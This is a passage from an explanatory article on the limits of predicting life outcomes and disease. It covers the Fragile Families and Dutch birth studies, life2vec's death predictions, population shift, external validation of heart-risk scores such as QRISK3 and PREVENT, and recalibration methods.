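The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, such as whether the child's biological parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Outcomes about parents had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for outcomes about the child.

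The automated method probably didn't cause these low scores, since it did about as well as the winning teams on the outcomes that the two projects shared. But Cantrell and colleagues didn't test language models or newer systems pretrained for tabular data, and a researcher who worked on a single outcome might do better. These results use only half of the families. Cantrell and colleagues plan to run their final procedure once on the other half, to guard against having tuned it to the first.

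A model with an R² of 0.03 can still give useful probabilities. The smoking model from the earlier example, which correctly gave non-smokers a 5% risk of a heart attack and smokers a 15% risk, has an R² of only 0.028 and an AUC of 0.64. The model that used both smoking and blood pressure has an R² of 0.056 and an AUC of 0.71. When an event happens to one person in ten, R² stays low unless the model can find people who are almost certain to experience it. Predictions of an outcome like eviction, with an R² of 0.05, are therefore closer in accuracy to predictions of many diseases, with AUCs of 0.7, than they look.

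### How a weak reference forecast flatters a model

Cantrell and colleagues also compared each chosen model with a regression that used a single, automatically picked variable. They define skill as the difference between the two R² values, which isn't quite the usual definition. The median skill was 0.01 overall and only 0.06 among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35.

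For 31% of the outcomes, the one-variable regression did better than the chosen model, even though that regression was one of the candidates. With so few families, the model that looked best during selection often wasn't the best on new people.

Height seemed to be an exception, but only because the simple regression left out the child's earlier height. The chosen model had an R² of 0.62, compared with 0.33 for a regression that used only the child's sex, which gave it a skill of 0.29. When the researchers added the child's height percentile at age nine to the regression, its R² rose to 0.62 and the skill disappeared. The complex model had learned little more than that boys end up taller than girls and that tall children become tall teenagers.

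The idea of skill comes from weather forecasting, which has two standard references. One is persistence, which assumes that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. The other is climatology, which uses the historical average for the date. Both have equivalents for people:

- For something that already has a value today, such as height, income or blood pressure, the reference should include the latest measurement.
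- For a first heart attack there is no earlier value, so the reference should be the rate for the person's age and sex or, as a harder test, an established score such as QRISK3.
- For something people plan, such as having a child, the reference should include what they say they intend to do.

In general, the right comparison for a new model is the best forecast that someone could easily make without it. If a paper reports a large gain, it is worth checking whether adding one obvious variable to that forecast would remove the gain.

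### life2vec and the trouble with 78.8%

Some researchers think predictive accuracy in the Fragile Families study was low because surveys are too small and too coarse. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) used national registers instead. Its model, life2vec, resembles Google's early language model BERT, but its "words" are jobs, salaries, addresses and diagnoses from the records of millions of Danes. The team gave it records from 2008 to 2015 and had it predict who would die in the next four years.

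For people up to age 55, life2vec scored 0.41 on a corrected form of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. That was 11% better than the reference forecasts, which included life tables, logistic regression and other neural networks.

Life2vec became famous for predicting death within four years with 78.8% accuracy among Danes aged 35 to 65, as Communications of the ACM reported. But half of the people in that test had died, according to The Milsource's *Can AI predict when you'll die?* (2023). In the general population, very few people of that age die within four years, so guessing that everyone will survive is quite accurate, as Salganik pointed out in Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*

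Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people die, and that the model is right about 78.8% of those who die and 78.8% of those who survive. It would correctly predict 79 of the deaths but also predict death for about 2,100 survivors. Fewer than 4% of the people predicted to die would actually die. That is more than three times the average risk, so the predictions contain information, but anyone who read "78.8% accurate" as the chance that their own prediction was right would be badly misled.

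According to the supplement to the published paper *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), the developers trained the model on roughly equal numbers of people who died and people who survived. Without a correction, its predicted probabilities of death would be far too high for the general population. The share of deaths it identified also fell with each year after the forecast date, which suggests it may do worse over ten years. The supplement states that the model isn't meant for judging individuals.

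### Births in the Netherlands

A Dutch competition allows a direct comparison between a small survey and a huge register. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The register's training set covered the jobs, taxes, housing and family ties of about 4 million people, with most of the data going back to the mid-1990s. The survey's training set had known outcomes for only 987 people, but it included their health, values, relationships and whether they intended to have children.

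The organisers used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted births that happened) and recall (the share of actual births that the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows the main results. The second row follows from the share of people who had a child, which was 15% in the register and 22% in the survey, but it isn't from the paper.

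| F1 score | Register | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on age, sex, education, partner and existing children | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Predicting a birth for everyone | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Regression on stated intentions only | – | 0.64 |
| Best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |

Sivak and colleagues write that the best models scored three times as high as the demographic regression. This overstates the models' advantage, because several teams had adjusted their cut-off to get the highest F1, while the regression predicted a birth only for people whose probability was above 50%. Few people reach that threshold when only 15% have a child. The regression scored lower than simply predicting a birth for everyone, so it is a poor baseline here, even if its probabilities were sensible.

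Stated intentions are a much better predictor. Only 38% of the survey models beat a regression that used intentions alone, and the best model's F1 score was 19% higher than the regression's. When the researchers removed intentions from two of the strongest models, performance dropped substantially.

Part of the gap in F1 between the survey and the register arises because F1 tends to be higher when the event is more common. After the researchers gave both datasets the same share of births, the best survey model scored 0.63 and the best register model 0.59, a difference within the margin of error. They also applied both models to the same people from the survey, and the survey model's mean squared error was 0.03 lower. That is a better comparison, although it rests on a few hundred people who had stayed in the survey. In both comparisons, the register's millions of extra people and decades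 of records didn't make up for its lack of information about people's plans. The two sources do complement each other, since adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 among the people who had both.

Two newer kinds of AI, a version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model, each scored 0.57 on the register data, slightly below the winning set of decision trees. In *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, Satish, Hafner and colleagues (2026) describe a similar language model, Cruijff, which they also trained to predict births, using text summaries of the lives of 6 million Dutch people. Cruijff was more accurate than a simple demographic baseline, but their conference abstract doesn't say by how much. Its predictions improved when the summaries included the output of a tree-based model, so the older method had apparently captured information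 that Cruijff didn't get from the text alone.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how well a perfect forecaster could do. They simulated a population in which only age, having a partner and intending to have a child matter. Couples who want a child try every month, but when they conceive and whether the pregnancy lasts depend on chance. Some couples who don't want a child have one because contraception fails. A model given all three traits reached an F1 of 0.94 on the simulated survey if contraceptive failure caused 1% of births, and 0.86 if it caused 17%.

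The best real model scores 0.76, which is below both figures. But in the simulation nobody changes their mind, splits up or meets someone new, so the real limit must be lower by an unknown amount.

### Why lives are hard to predict

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, looked for explanations by talking to people. They interviewed 73 members of 40 families from the Fragile Families study, and deliberately included many children whose grades the best model had predicted badly. They divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

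expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people who look identical in the data. If two children have the same 12,942 answers but different grades, any model must give them the same prediction, which will be wrong for at least one of them. Learning error is the difference between the model's prediction and the true average for children with the same answers.

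The interviews suggest several sources of irreducible error. Some error comes from events after the forecast date. Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died when she was between 9 and 15, and she later dropped out of school. Other causes existed by then but weren't in the data. Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school and her grandparents gave her a home. The model predicted a grade average of 3.04 out of 4 for Lola, but her actual average was 3.75.

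A survey can also measure a cause too roughly. At age nine, Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. That answer did not capture that they fought physically and that her mother sometimes threw her out. The model predicted 2.71 and she got 1.25.

Finally, the outcome itself can be noisy. Charles usually did well at his online school, but the survey asked about a term when he attended from the basement and played video games. He got 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15, and his grades recovered once his mother noticed. Cantrell and colleagues found signs of the same problem across their outcomes. Scales that combine several answers had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the other outcomes, presumably because some of the noise averages out.

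These stories can't show how much each cause matters, because an interviewer who asks about a surprising grade will usually hear a plausible reason for it. A more informative finding is that different things had mattered to different children, and the interviews didn't turn up a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling any of this error irreducible. What looks like chance with today's data may become predictable with better measurements, and nobody can tell how close researchers are to the true limit. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Lundberg and colleagues call error irreducible if it can't be reduced with a given set of variables. But Yan and Rahal are right that low scores so far don't prove that an outcome is unpredictable. They also note that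 the limit depends on what is being predicted. It is easier to predict whether someone will have a child than when, and easier to predict their vote in the next election than in the third election from now.

### Which of these errors better AI could remove

A better model can directly reduce only learning error. Learning error could be large in a survey, because there are far more possible combinations of answers than families. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even a model with 1,000 variables and an interaction between each pair has 500,500 numbers to estimate. Liu and colleagues argue that language models such as their LifeSentence need data from fewer people, because they have already learned a lot about education, work and health from their training text.

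However, the Dutch results suggest that learning error isn't the main problem in predicting births. The best register model hardly improved when trained on more than about 100,000 people, although 4 million were available. Very different methods reached similar scores, and combining them didn't help. All five of the best models missed the same 21% of people in the register test who had a child. This evidence isn't conclusive, because all the teams used the same data and had limited time and computing power. A much more capable model might find patterns they all overlooked.

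AI could probably do more about causes that are missing from the data. No survey question covered Lola's neighbour, but the neighbour might have appeared in a teacher's notes or in something Lola wrote. A language model can turn such material into predictors, as in the study of age-11 essays. But someone must have collected the material before the forecast date, and people may have good reasons not to share it.

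No model can eliminate the error caused by events that happen after it makes a prediction. It can estimate how many children will lose a parent in the next six years, and perhaps which children are at higher risk, but it can't identify exactly which ones will. More of these events happen over ten years than over six. A model also can't remove random error in the recorded outcomes. If such error accounts for 40% of the variation in reported grades, even a perfect model will have an R² of at most 0.6.

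This doesn't prevent a forecast from being well calibrated, but it does limit how far a model's probabilities can move from the average. So if a system gives many people risks close to 0% or 100% for an outcome nobody else can predict, it is more likely to be overconfident than exceptionally good.

### Disease and death compared with social outcomes

Disease and death seem much easier to predict than grades or evictions. Heart-risk models for English patients have a C-index of about 0.87, and Delphi-2M's average AUC is 0.70 even ten years before a diagnosis.

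Part of the difference comes from age. The patients in the English data varied widely in age, which made them easier to rank, while the Fragile Families children were all about the same age. Diseases are also harder to predict when age varies less. For example, Aladynoulli had a lower AUC for cardiovascular disease among people aged 39 to 50.

Deaths in middle age can also depend on events that no record contains beforehand. Savcisens and colleagues looked at five people who died although life2vec had placed them among those most likely to survive. Two had accidents, two had cancer and one had a heart attack.

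How predictable an outcome is depends more on how much of it already exists on the forecast date than on whether it is medical or social. Household income and the parents' marriage are social outcomes, but they were among the most predictable of the 484 because they tend to persist, as height and weight do. Diabetes often develops slowly enough for a blood test to show signs of it before diagnosis, which is why HbA1c alone predicted it better than Delphi-2M did. Evictions, layoffs and fatal accidents have fewer early signs.

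For a ten-year forecast of heart disease, an AUC of 0.75 is unremarkable in adults of all ages but would be impressive among people who are all 45. An R² of 0.5 for a teenager's grades would be far above what any of 160 teams achieved when predicting six years ahead, and the first thing to check would be whether the model had seen information from after the forecast date.

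## Tests on later years and on other populations

A model can do well on held-out people from its own archive and then fail on people who live later or somewhere else. Population shift is the general name for a difference between the people or conditions a model learned from and those it is used on. Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, distinguish three forms:

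- The people differ. A diabetes clinic, for example, sees more high-risk patients than a family doctor does. Medical researchers call this a difference in case mix.
- The event becomes more or less common, as heart failure did in England during the years they studied.
- The relation between people's traits and the event changes. High blood pressure would be a weaker sign of danger, for example, if most people who had it took an effective new drug.

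The invented example of 1,000 people grouped by smoking and blood pressure illustrates all three. The model uses both traits to forecast risks of 0%, 10%, 10% and 20% for the four groups. The table gives the real risks in four situations.

| Situation | Non-smokers, normal blood pressure | Non-smokers, high blood pressure | Smokers, normal blood pressure | Smokers, high blood pressure | Observed-to-expected ratio | AUC |
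|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original population | 0% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| A clinic that sees only people with high blood pressure | – | 10% | – | 20% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| The event becomes half as common | 0% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Doctors give a new drug to smokers with high blood pressure | 0% | 10% | 10% | 4% | 0.60 | 0.57 |

In the clinic, every forecast is still right, but the AUC falls because the people with no risk, who were the easiest to rank, are missing. When the event becomes half as common, the ranking barely changes, but the forecasts are twice as high as they should be. The new drug makes both the ranking and the forecasts less accurate, because the people with the highest forecasts are no longer the ones at highest risk.

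A change in how a risk factor relates to the event can also look like a change in how common the event is. If the drug instead removed all the extra risk that comes with high blood pressure, the real risks would be 0%, 0%, 10% and 10%. The ratio (0.50), the AUC (0.70) and the calibration plot would all be the same as when the event became half as common. Halving every forecast would correct the model in that earlier case, but here it would give non-smokers with high blood pressure a 5% risk when their real risk is 0%. Researchers can tell the two cases apart only by checking the groups separately.

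### When a lower AUC is no cause for alarm

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, explains why calibration and AUC react differently to case mix. A ten-year forecast of a heart attack mostly uses traits that help cause heart attacks, such as age and cholesterol. If a clinic has older patients but age has the same effect on them, forecasts that were right before are still right, and only the AUC changes. A diagnosis works the other way round, because the disease causes the symptoms. If the disease becomes more common but produces the same symptoms, the AUC stays the same and the probabilities become wrong.

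For a ten-year forecast, AUC should change in a new population, but a marked change in calibration deserves investigation. van Amsterdam checked the theory on 1,170 published tests of 342 heart-disease models. The relative change in AUC had about eight times as much variance for forecasts as for diagnoses, as the theory predicts. But only 11 of the models were diagnostic, and the data didn't include calibration, so that half of the theory remains untested.

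The theory also fails if the model leaves out a trait that differs between populations. The model that uses only smoking would forecast 5% and 15% in the high-blood-pressure clinic, where the real risks are 10% and 20%. Its observed-to-expected ratio there would be 1.5. Every real model leaves something out, so a change in case mix can worsen calibration too.

Case mix can have a large effect on the AUC. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a test of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences in patients' characteristics raised the median to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike. These patients came from clinical trials, which tend to admit similar people.

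Models like QRISK3 have a C-index of about 0.87 among English patients, but *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* (2026) cites about 0.72 for women and 0.70 for men in UK Biobank, where people's ages vary less. QRISK3 also overestimated risk for these volunteers, who are healthier than the general population.

Validators can allow for case mix by comparing the model with age alone in each place. *Development and validation of a dementia risk prediction model* (2026) reports a dementia score's AUC in seven countries and territories, from 0.70 in Mexico to 0.82 in Peru. Age alone also had a higher AUC in Peru, at 0.79 compared with 0.69 in Mexico. Across all seven places, the score improved on age alone by only 0.01 to 0.06.

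### Following a model from year to year

Li and colleagues used the records of 1.1 million English patients from 1985 to 2015 to test how well models stay accurate over time. They compared BEHRT, a neural network that processes a patient's diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures in order, with random forests and three standard risk scores (QRISK3, Framingham and ASSIGN) that they refitted to the same records. All the models predicted heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease over five years.

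On held-out people, BEHRT had an AUC of about 0.95 for each disease, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for QRISK3. When Li and colleagues kept three northern regions out of the training data and tested the models there, BEHRT's AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.04 and QRISK3's by only about 0.01, though BEHRT still ranked people best. A flexible model can learn more patterns that hold only where it was trained.

To test the models over time, Li and colleagues trained them on patients whose forecast date fell in 2000 or earlier and tested them on each later year up to 2010. Every model's AUC fell as the test year moved further from the training period, more for heart failure and stroke than for coronary disease. It fell more for BEHRT and the random forests than for the standard scores. Calibration also got worse, especially for heart failure, the disease whose frequency had changed substantially. Patients'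 recorded traits had changed little apart from blood pressure and smoking, so they suspect that the relation between traits and disease had changed as well.

They then retrained the models every year, leaving a five-year gap each time so that the training outcomes would already have been known. With retraining, the AUC varied by less than 2% between years, but calibration hardly improved.

The first of these tests over time was easier than real forecasting, because the model that made forecasts for patients from 2001 had learned from the five-year outcomes of patients from 2000, which were not known until 2005. Li and colleagues also dropped everyone whose five-year outcome was unknown, which cut the heart failure group from about 3 million people to 955,000 and made the event look more common than it was. An AUC of 0.95 is so far above other results from English records that it would be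 worth checking whether the model used information from after the forecast date.

Other studies have found that models' ranking of people by risk holds up better over time than their calibration. Van Calster and colleagues describe models built on data from 2003 patients to predict kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals. By 2012 the models' AUC was still around 0.75, but they had increasingly overestimated the risk as the injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

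EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, had a stable AUC of 0.79 to 0.85 in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, but it increasingly overestimated mortality. Predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6% because surgeons were operating on older and sicker patients, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% because surgery and aftercare improved. The ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 0.73 to 0.37.

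*Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* (2024) found that QRISK3 now overestimates risk for high-risk people in England. The paper also introduces a proposed successor, QR4.

### The built-in delay

Testing a ten-year forecast in 2026 requires people who entered the study by 2016 and then received the medical care of 2016 to 2026. A model trained directly on ten-year outcomes learned from people who entered a study a decade before that, by 2006.

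| Stage | People enter by | Outcomes known by |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | 2006 | 2016 |
| Testing it | 2016 | 2026 |
| Using it | 2026 | 2036 |

If the model was perfectly calibrated for the people who entered in 2006 and risk then fell by 4% a year, as cardiovascular disease did in England, the observed-to-expected ratio would be 0.66 in the test and 0.44 in use. Even a correctly run test would therefore understate how much the model overestimates risk today.

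In *Temporal recalibration for improving prognostic model development and risk predictions*, Booth, Riley and colleagues (2020) used American cancer registries to measure how older training data affects ten-year predictions. They built a model from 48,861 people diagnosed with colon cancer between 1996 and 2005, then tested it on 5,601 people diagnosed in 2006 and followed until 2015. Although the test patients were diagnosed only a year after the last training patients, the model put their ten-year risk of dying from the cancer 16–17% too high. In the training data, deaths eight or nine years after diagnosis could only come from patients diagnosed in the 1990s, who had older treatment. The model still ranked patients by risk reasonably well (its C-index was 0.788), so checking the ranking alone would not have revealed the error. Using death rates from only the two latest years of the training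 data cut the error to 9–10%.

Newer data can make a forecast more current, but its ten-year outcomes still take ten years to observe. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues point out in *Targeted validation* (2022) that some gap in time always remains, because doctors use a model after it has been tested. Researchers can shorten the gap by following people for less time, but then they test only part of the ten-year forecast.

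### PREVENT and SCORE2 around the world

*Multinational validation of the PREVENT and SCORE2 cardiovascular risk equations* (Neuen, Major and colleagues, 2026) tested two current heart scores in 44 observational cohorts and 18 randomised trials. The American Heart Association publishes PREVENT for people aged 30 to 79, and European doctors use SCORE2 for people aged 40 and over. The test included PREVENT forecasts for 6.4 million people, of whom about 294,000 had a cardiovascular event, and SCORE2 forecasts for 5.4 million, of whom about 258,000 did. Both scores ranked people well by risk and were generally well calibrated in North America, Europe, Asia and the multiregional trials.

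Both scores are used for ten-year forecasts, but the average follow-up was 5.1 years. Although some people must have been followed for longer, much of the evidence concerns the first five years. Suppose a 12% ten-year risk consists of 5% in the first five years and 7% in the next five, when the person is older. A five-year test can confirm the 5%, but the 7% depends on the assumption that risk keeps rising as it did in the original data.

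Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024) followed people for ten years in *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, using data that represent 172.9 million Americans. PREVENT ranked these people by risk very well and was better calibrated than the older Pooled Cohort Equations. However, this result covers only fatal events, while PREVENT also predicts heart attacks, strokes and heart failure that people survive, so the result supports PREVENT's ranking more than its percentages.

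Even new studies often test predictions over less than ten years. *Prediction of incident heart failure in established atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease* (2026) checked a heart-failure model at ten years where the data allowed, and at nine, five or only two or three years elsewhere.

Good average performance can also hide large differences between groups. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (2026) gives a calibration ratio, ideally 1, for each ethnic group in an American population. The ratio was 0.84 for White people and 1.18 for Asian people, so the equations erred in opposite directions. Among Asian groups, it ranged from 1.04 for Southeast Asian people to 1.39 for Korean people. On average, the same forecast therefore corresponded to real risks that differed by a factor of about 1.65 between White and Korean people. The C-index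 varied much less, from 0.74 to 0.81.

Calibration can also vary between countries. QR4 was well calibrated in England but somewhat miscalibrated in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. SCORE2 has separate versions for four European regions, according to *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline*.

A prediction interval is a useful way to report such variation because it gives the range of results to expect in the next place. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of hospital patients in 16 countries. The ratio of observed to expected deaths averaged 0.65, but its 95% prediction interval ran from 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital that adopted the model could find that it predicted about four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many.

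Equipment can also cause differences, especially for AI models that read images. In another of their examples, a neural network predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms. When they also matched details such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing. Testing the network at a hospital with different scanners would have revealed its reliance on these details. Delphi-2M lost little accuracy in a comparable test on Danish registers.

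### How many events a test needs

The precision of a calibration test depends mainly on how many people have the event. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller outcome group, which for most diseases means the people who get the disease. If the number of events varies by chance in the usual way, the 95% margin around the observed-to-expected ratio is roughly

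± 2 / √(number of events)

With 100 events, the margin of error is about 20%, so a test could easily miss forecasts that are 15% too high. Reducing the margin to 5% requires 1,600 events. If 7% of people have the event within ten years, researchers would have to follow almost 23,000 people for the full period. They would need as many again for each group they wanted to check with the same precision.

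Many tests are far smaller. *Incremental Predictive Value of Post-Baseline Surgery and the Impact of Temporal Coding* (2026) tested a model of death within 180 days from a heart infection. The model was developed on patients treated in 2008–2017 and tested on 123 patients from 2018–2026, 41 of whom died. The ratio of observed to expected deaths was 1.27, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.88, so the forecasts could have been anywhere from slightly too high to little more than half as high as they should have been. *Predicting short- to medium-term care home admission risk in older adults* (2024) reviewed nine tests of models that predict who will move into a care home. Seven had fewer than 100 admissions, and only one reported calibration.

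### Whether any model is ever "validated"

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody should call a prediction model validated, because patients and hospitals' measurement methods differ between places and change over time. A successful test shows only that the model worked in one place and period. They also question the requirement by some journals that every new model come with an external test, since developers may choose the one setting where the result looks good. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (2024) adds that readers can mistake the word "validated" for approval, even though many models that have been through validation perform poorly.

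Sperrin and colleagues had proposed a narrower use of the word "validated" two months earlier. They accept that it means nothing by itself, but say a model can be validated *for* a named population and setting. Their example is T-MACS, which estimates whether emergency patients with chest pain are having a heart attack. Its developers built and tested it in Manchester hospitals, which supports using it there. A London hospital would need its own test. But if T-MACS performed similarly in many British hospitals, that would give some confidence about hospitals that hadn't tested it.

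The two positions are close. Van Calster and colleagues agree that good, consistent results from dozens of varied places would be reassuring, though they wouldn't guarantee good results in the next place or in the future. It is still unclear how much each extra test adds. Van Amsterdam points out that if both the AUC and the calibration stay the same everywhere, the test populations may have been too alike. A model has therefore passed a harder test if its calibration holds while its AUC changes.

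Repeated tests can support a claim such as "among English adults aged 40 to 69 who entered in 2014–2016, the ten-year observed-to-expected ratio was between 0.95 and 1.05". A developer can make such a claim about a model with a defined use. But people of any age in any country can use a general assistant, so a good result in one population covers only a small part of its use.

### Making the test population resemble the target

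Sometimes researchers know who lives in the target population but not yet what will happen to them. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, show how to estimate a model's performance there by reweighting people from elsewhere whose outcomes are known. They pool the two groups, estimate from each person's traits how likely that person is to come from the target, and give each person with a known outcome the weight

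P(target | traits) / P(source | traits)

If the source has 800 people in their fifties and 200 in their seventies, while a target sample of the same size has 400 and 600, then each person in the source who is in their fifties gets a weight of 400/800 = 0.5, and each person in their seventies gets a weight of 600/200 = 3.

| | Forecast | Observed risk | Expected events in source | Observed events in source | Expected after weighting | Observed after weighting |
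|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifties | 5% | 5% | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Seventies | 20% | 15% | 40 | 30 | 120 | 90 |
| Total | | | 80 | 70 | 140 | 110 |

The observed-to-expected ratio is 0.88 in the source but 0.79 in the target, because the model's errors are concentrated among older people and the target has more older people. The target ratio is also less certain, because 30 real events now represent 90 of the 110.

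The method works even for a badly built model, but it assumes that people with the same traits have the same risk in both populations and that every kind of person in the target also occurs in the source. If the source has nobody over 85, calculating a weight for that age group would require dividing by zero. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) discusses this problem for treatment effects and advises researchers to apply the trial's age limit to the target.

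*Transportability without positivity* (2023) objects that this no longer answers the original question. Researchers could instead leave age out of the weighting, but that works only if age hardly matters, which is rarely true of a ten-year health forecast. The paper proposes filling the gap with simulation, so the result for the missing people depends on what the researchers assume about them.

*Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024) describes a more transparent option, in which researchers estimate the result for the well-represented part of the target and try a range of assumptions for the rest. Suppose the target above also includes 100 people over 85, for whom the model expects 40 events. If the true number could be anything from 20 to 60, the overall ratio lies between 130/180 = 0.72 and 170/180 = 0.94. That range is too wide to settle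 whether the forecasts are usable, but reporting it is more honest than reporting 0.79 for everyone.

### Changes that no archive contains

Reweighting records from 2016 can match the ages and smoking habits of patients in 2026, but it can't account for the drugs patients will take over the next ten years. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (2023) dealt with a sudden change in hospital records in October 2015 by using the next three months of data to reweight the older records. Three months of new data would be only partly useful for a ten-year forecast, because they describe the current patients but contain almost no information about their later outcomes.

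Suppose a new class of drugs arrives in December 2028 and cuts the risk of a heart attack by 30%. If the woman who received a 12% forecast in December 2026 starts taking the drug then, she will have two years at her old risk and eight at the lower one. Assuming her risk is spread evenly over the decade, her ten-year risk falls to about 9%. If half of the people like her take the drug, the ratio of observed to predicted heart attacks for the group will be 0.88. But the size of the effect depends on when the drug arrives, how well it works and who takes it, and a test on records that end in 2026 can't measure any of these. Van Amsterdam notes that once a new setting changes how the outcome comes about, data from the old settings don't determine either the calibration or the AUC.

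A general assistant may have an advantage here over a model trained only on patient records, such as Delphi-2M. The assistant's training data may include trial results for a new drug, so it could lower its risk forecasts before any ten-year records reflect the drug's effect, which Delphi-2M can't do. But those forecasts could also overestimate the drug's benefit or how many people will take it, and researchers can't use archived records to check whether the lower forecasts are accurate.

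Developers can at least run their forecasts under several assumptions about future treatment. Past drift suggests how widely those assumptions should vary. For example, EuroSCORE's observed-to-expected ratio halved in ten years.

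## Recalibration and what it can repair

Researchers can often correct forecasts that are consistently too high or too low without building a new model. The American Pooled Cohort Equations have made large errors of this kind. They appeared in 2013 but use data from older studies, from a time when heart attacks and strokes were more common.

*Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2024) applied the equations to 307,931 members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health system. All were Black or White, aged 40 to 75, and free of cardiovascular disease and diabetes. The forecasts used their records as of September 2009, and follow-up lasted up to ten years. The equations predicted 68% more events than occurred among White women and 125% more than occurred among Black men. On average, a forecast of 12% therefore meant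 a real risk of about 7% for these women and 5% for these men.

Some of the gap depends on how researchers count events. When Zhang and colleagues also counted heart attacks that hospitals had listed as a secondary diagnosis, the largest overestimate fell from 125% to 106%. Follow-up also stopped when a member started taking a statin, so treatment may explain part of the rest. In two research studies with 13,863 participants, where staff checked each event against set criteria, the overestimates were only 22% to 48%. *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* reports that Framingham also overestimated risk, predicting 1.44 times as many events as happened in a test group from one of those two studies.

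Zhang and colleagues then recalibrated the equations for each combination of sex and race. They kept the weight of each risk factor and replaced only the baseline risk and the average values of the risk factors. This brought the average forecast closer to the observed risk in every group except White women. The C-index, between 0.69 and 0.74 in the Californian data, did not change. They fitted and checked the new values on the same people, which is an easier test than one on new patients.

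### Four ways to update a model

The simplest updates use one formula:

logit(new risk) = *a* + *b* × logit(old risk)

The logit of a risk *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. Recalibrating on this scale keeps the new risk between 0% and 100%. The intercept *a* moves all forecasts up or down, and the slope *b* spreads them out or pulls them together.

Suppose people with a forecast of 12% have an actual risk of 7%, roughly as the White women in California did. The logit of 12% is −1.99 and the logit of 7% is −2.59, so with *b* = 1 the intercept *a* is about −0.6. For a person with a forecast of 10%, recalibration changes the logit from −2.20 to −2.79, which is a risk of 5.8%. The 2018 American cholesterol guideline uses 7.5% as one of its cut-points for considering statins, so this person drops below it, as does everyone else whose old forecast was between 7.5% and 12.8%.

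A shift can't correct every error in the numbers. Suppose people given 3% do have a 3% risk, but people given 20% have only a 12% risk. Lowering everyone's odds enough to correct the 20% would turn the correct 3% into 1.7%. With *a* = −1.0 and *b* = 0.71, the formula gets both right.

If neither number is enough, researchers can re-estimate the weight of every predictor, or start again.

| Update | What researchers estimate | What it can repair |
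|---|---|---|
| Shift the level | *a* | Forecasts that are all too high or all too low |
| Rescale the slope | *a* and *b* | Forecasts that are also too extreme, or too close together |
| Re-estimate the coefficients | The weight of each predictor | Risk factors that matter more or less than they used to |
| Rebuild | New predictors, or a new kind of model | Important information that the old model lacks |

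As long as *b* is positive, the first two updates keep everyone in the same order, so they can't change the AUC. (If men and women get separate corrections, the order can change between the sexes but not within them.)

Some AI developers replace the formula with isotonic regression, which fits a series of rising steps of any shape. *CARDINAL Predicts Cardiovascular Risk From Non-contrast Cardiac CT* (2026) used it on ten-year forecasts from heart scans. The average gap between forecast and observed risk fell from 11.7 percentage points to 5.8, which is still large. Isotonic regression also gives everyone on the same step the same risk. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) tested a health-record model's two- and five-year predictions and found that these ties lowered the AUC for dementia. Platt scaling, the machine-learning name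 for fitting *a* and *b*, restored calibration without that loss.

### Before and after in the Kailuan study

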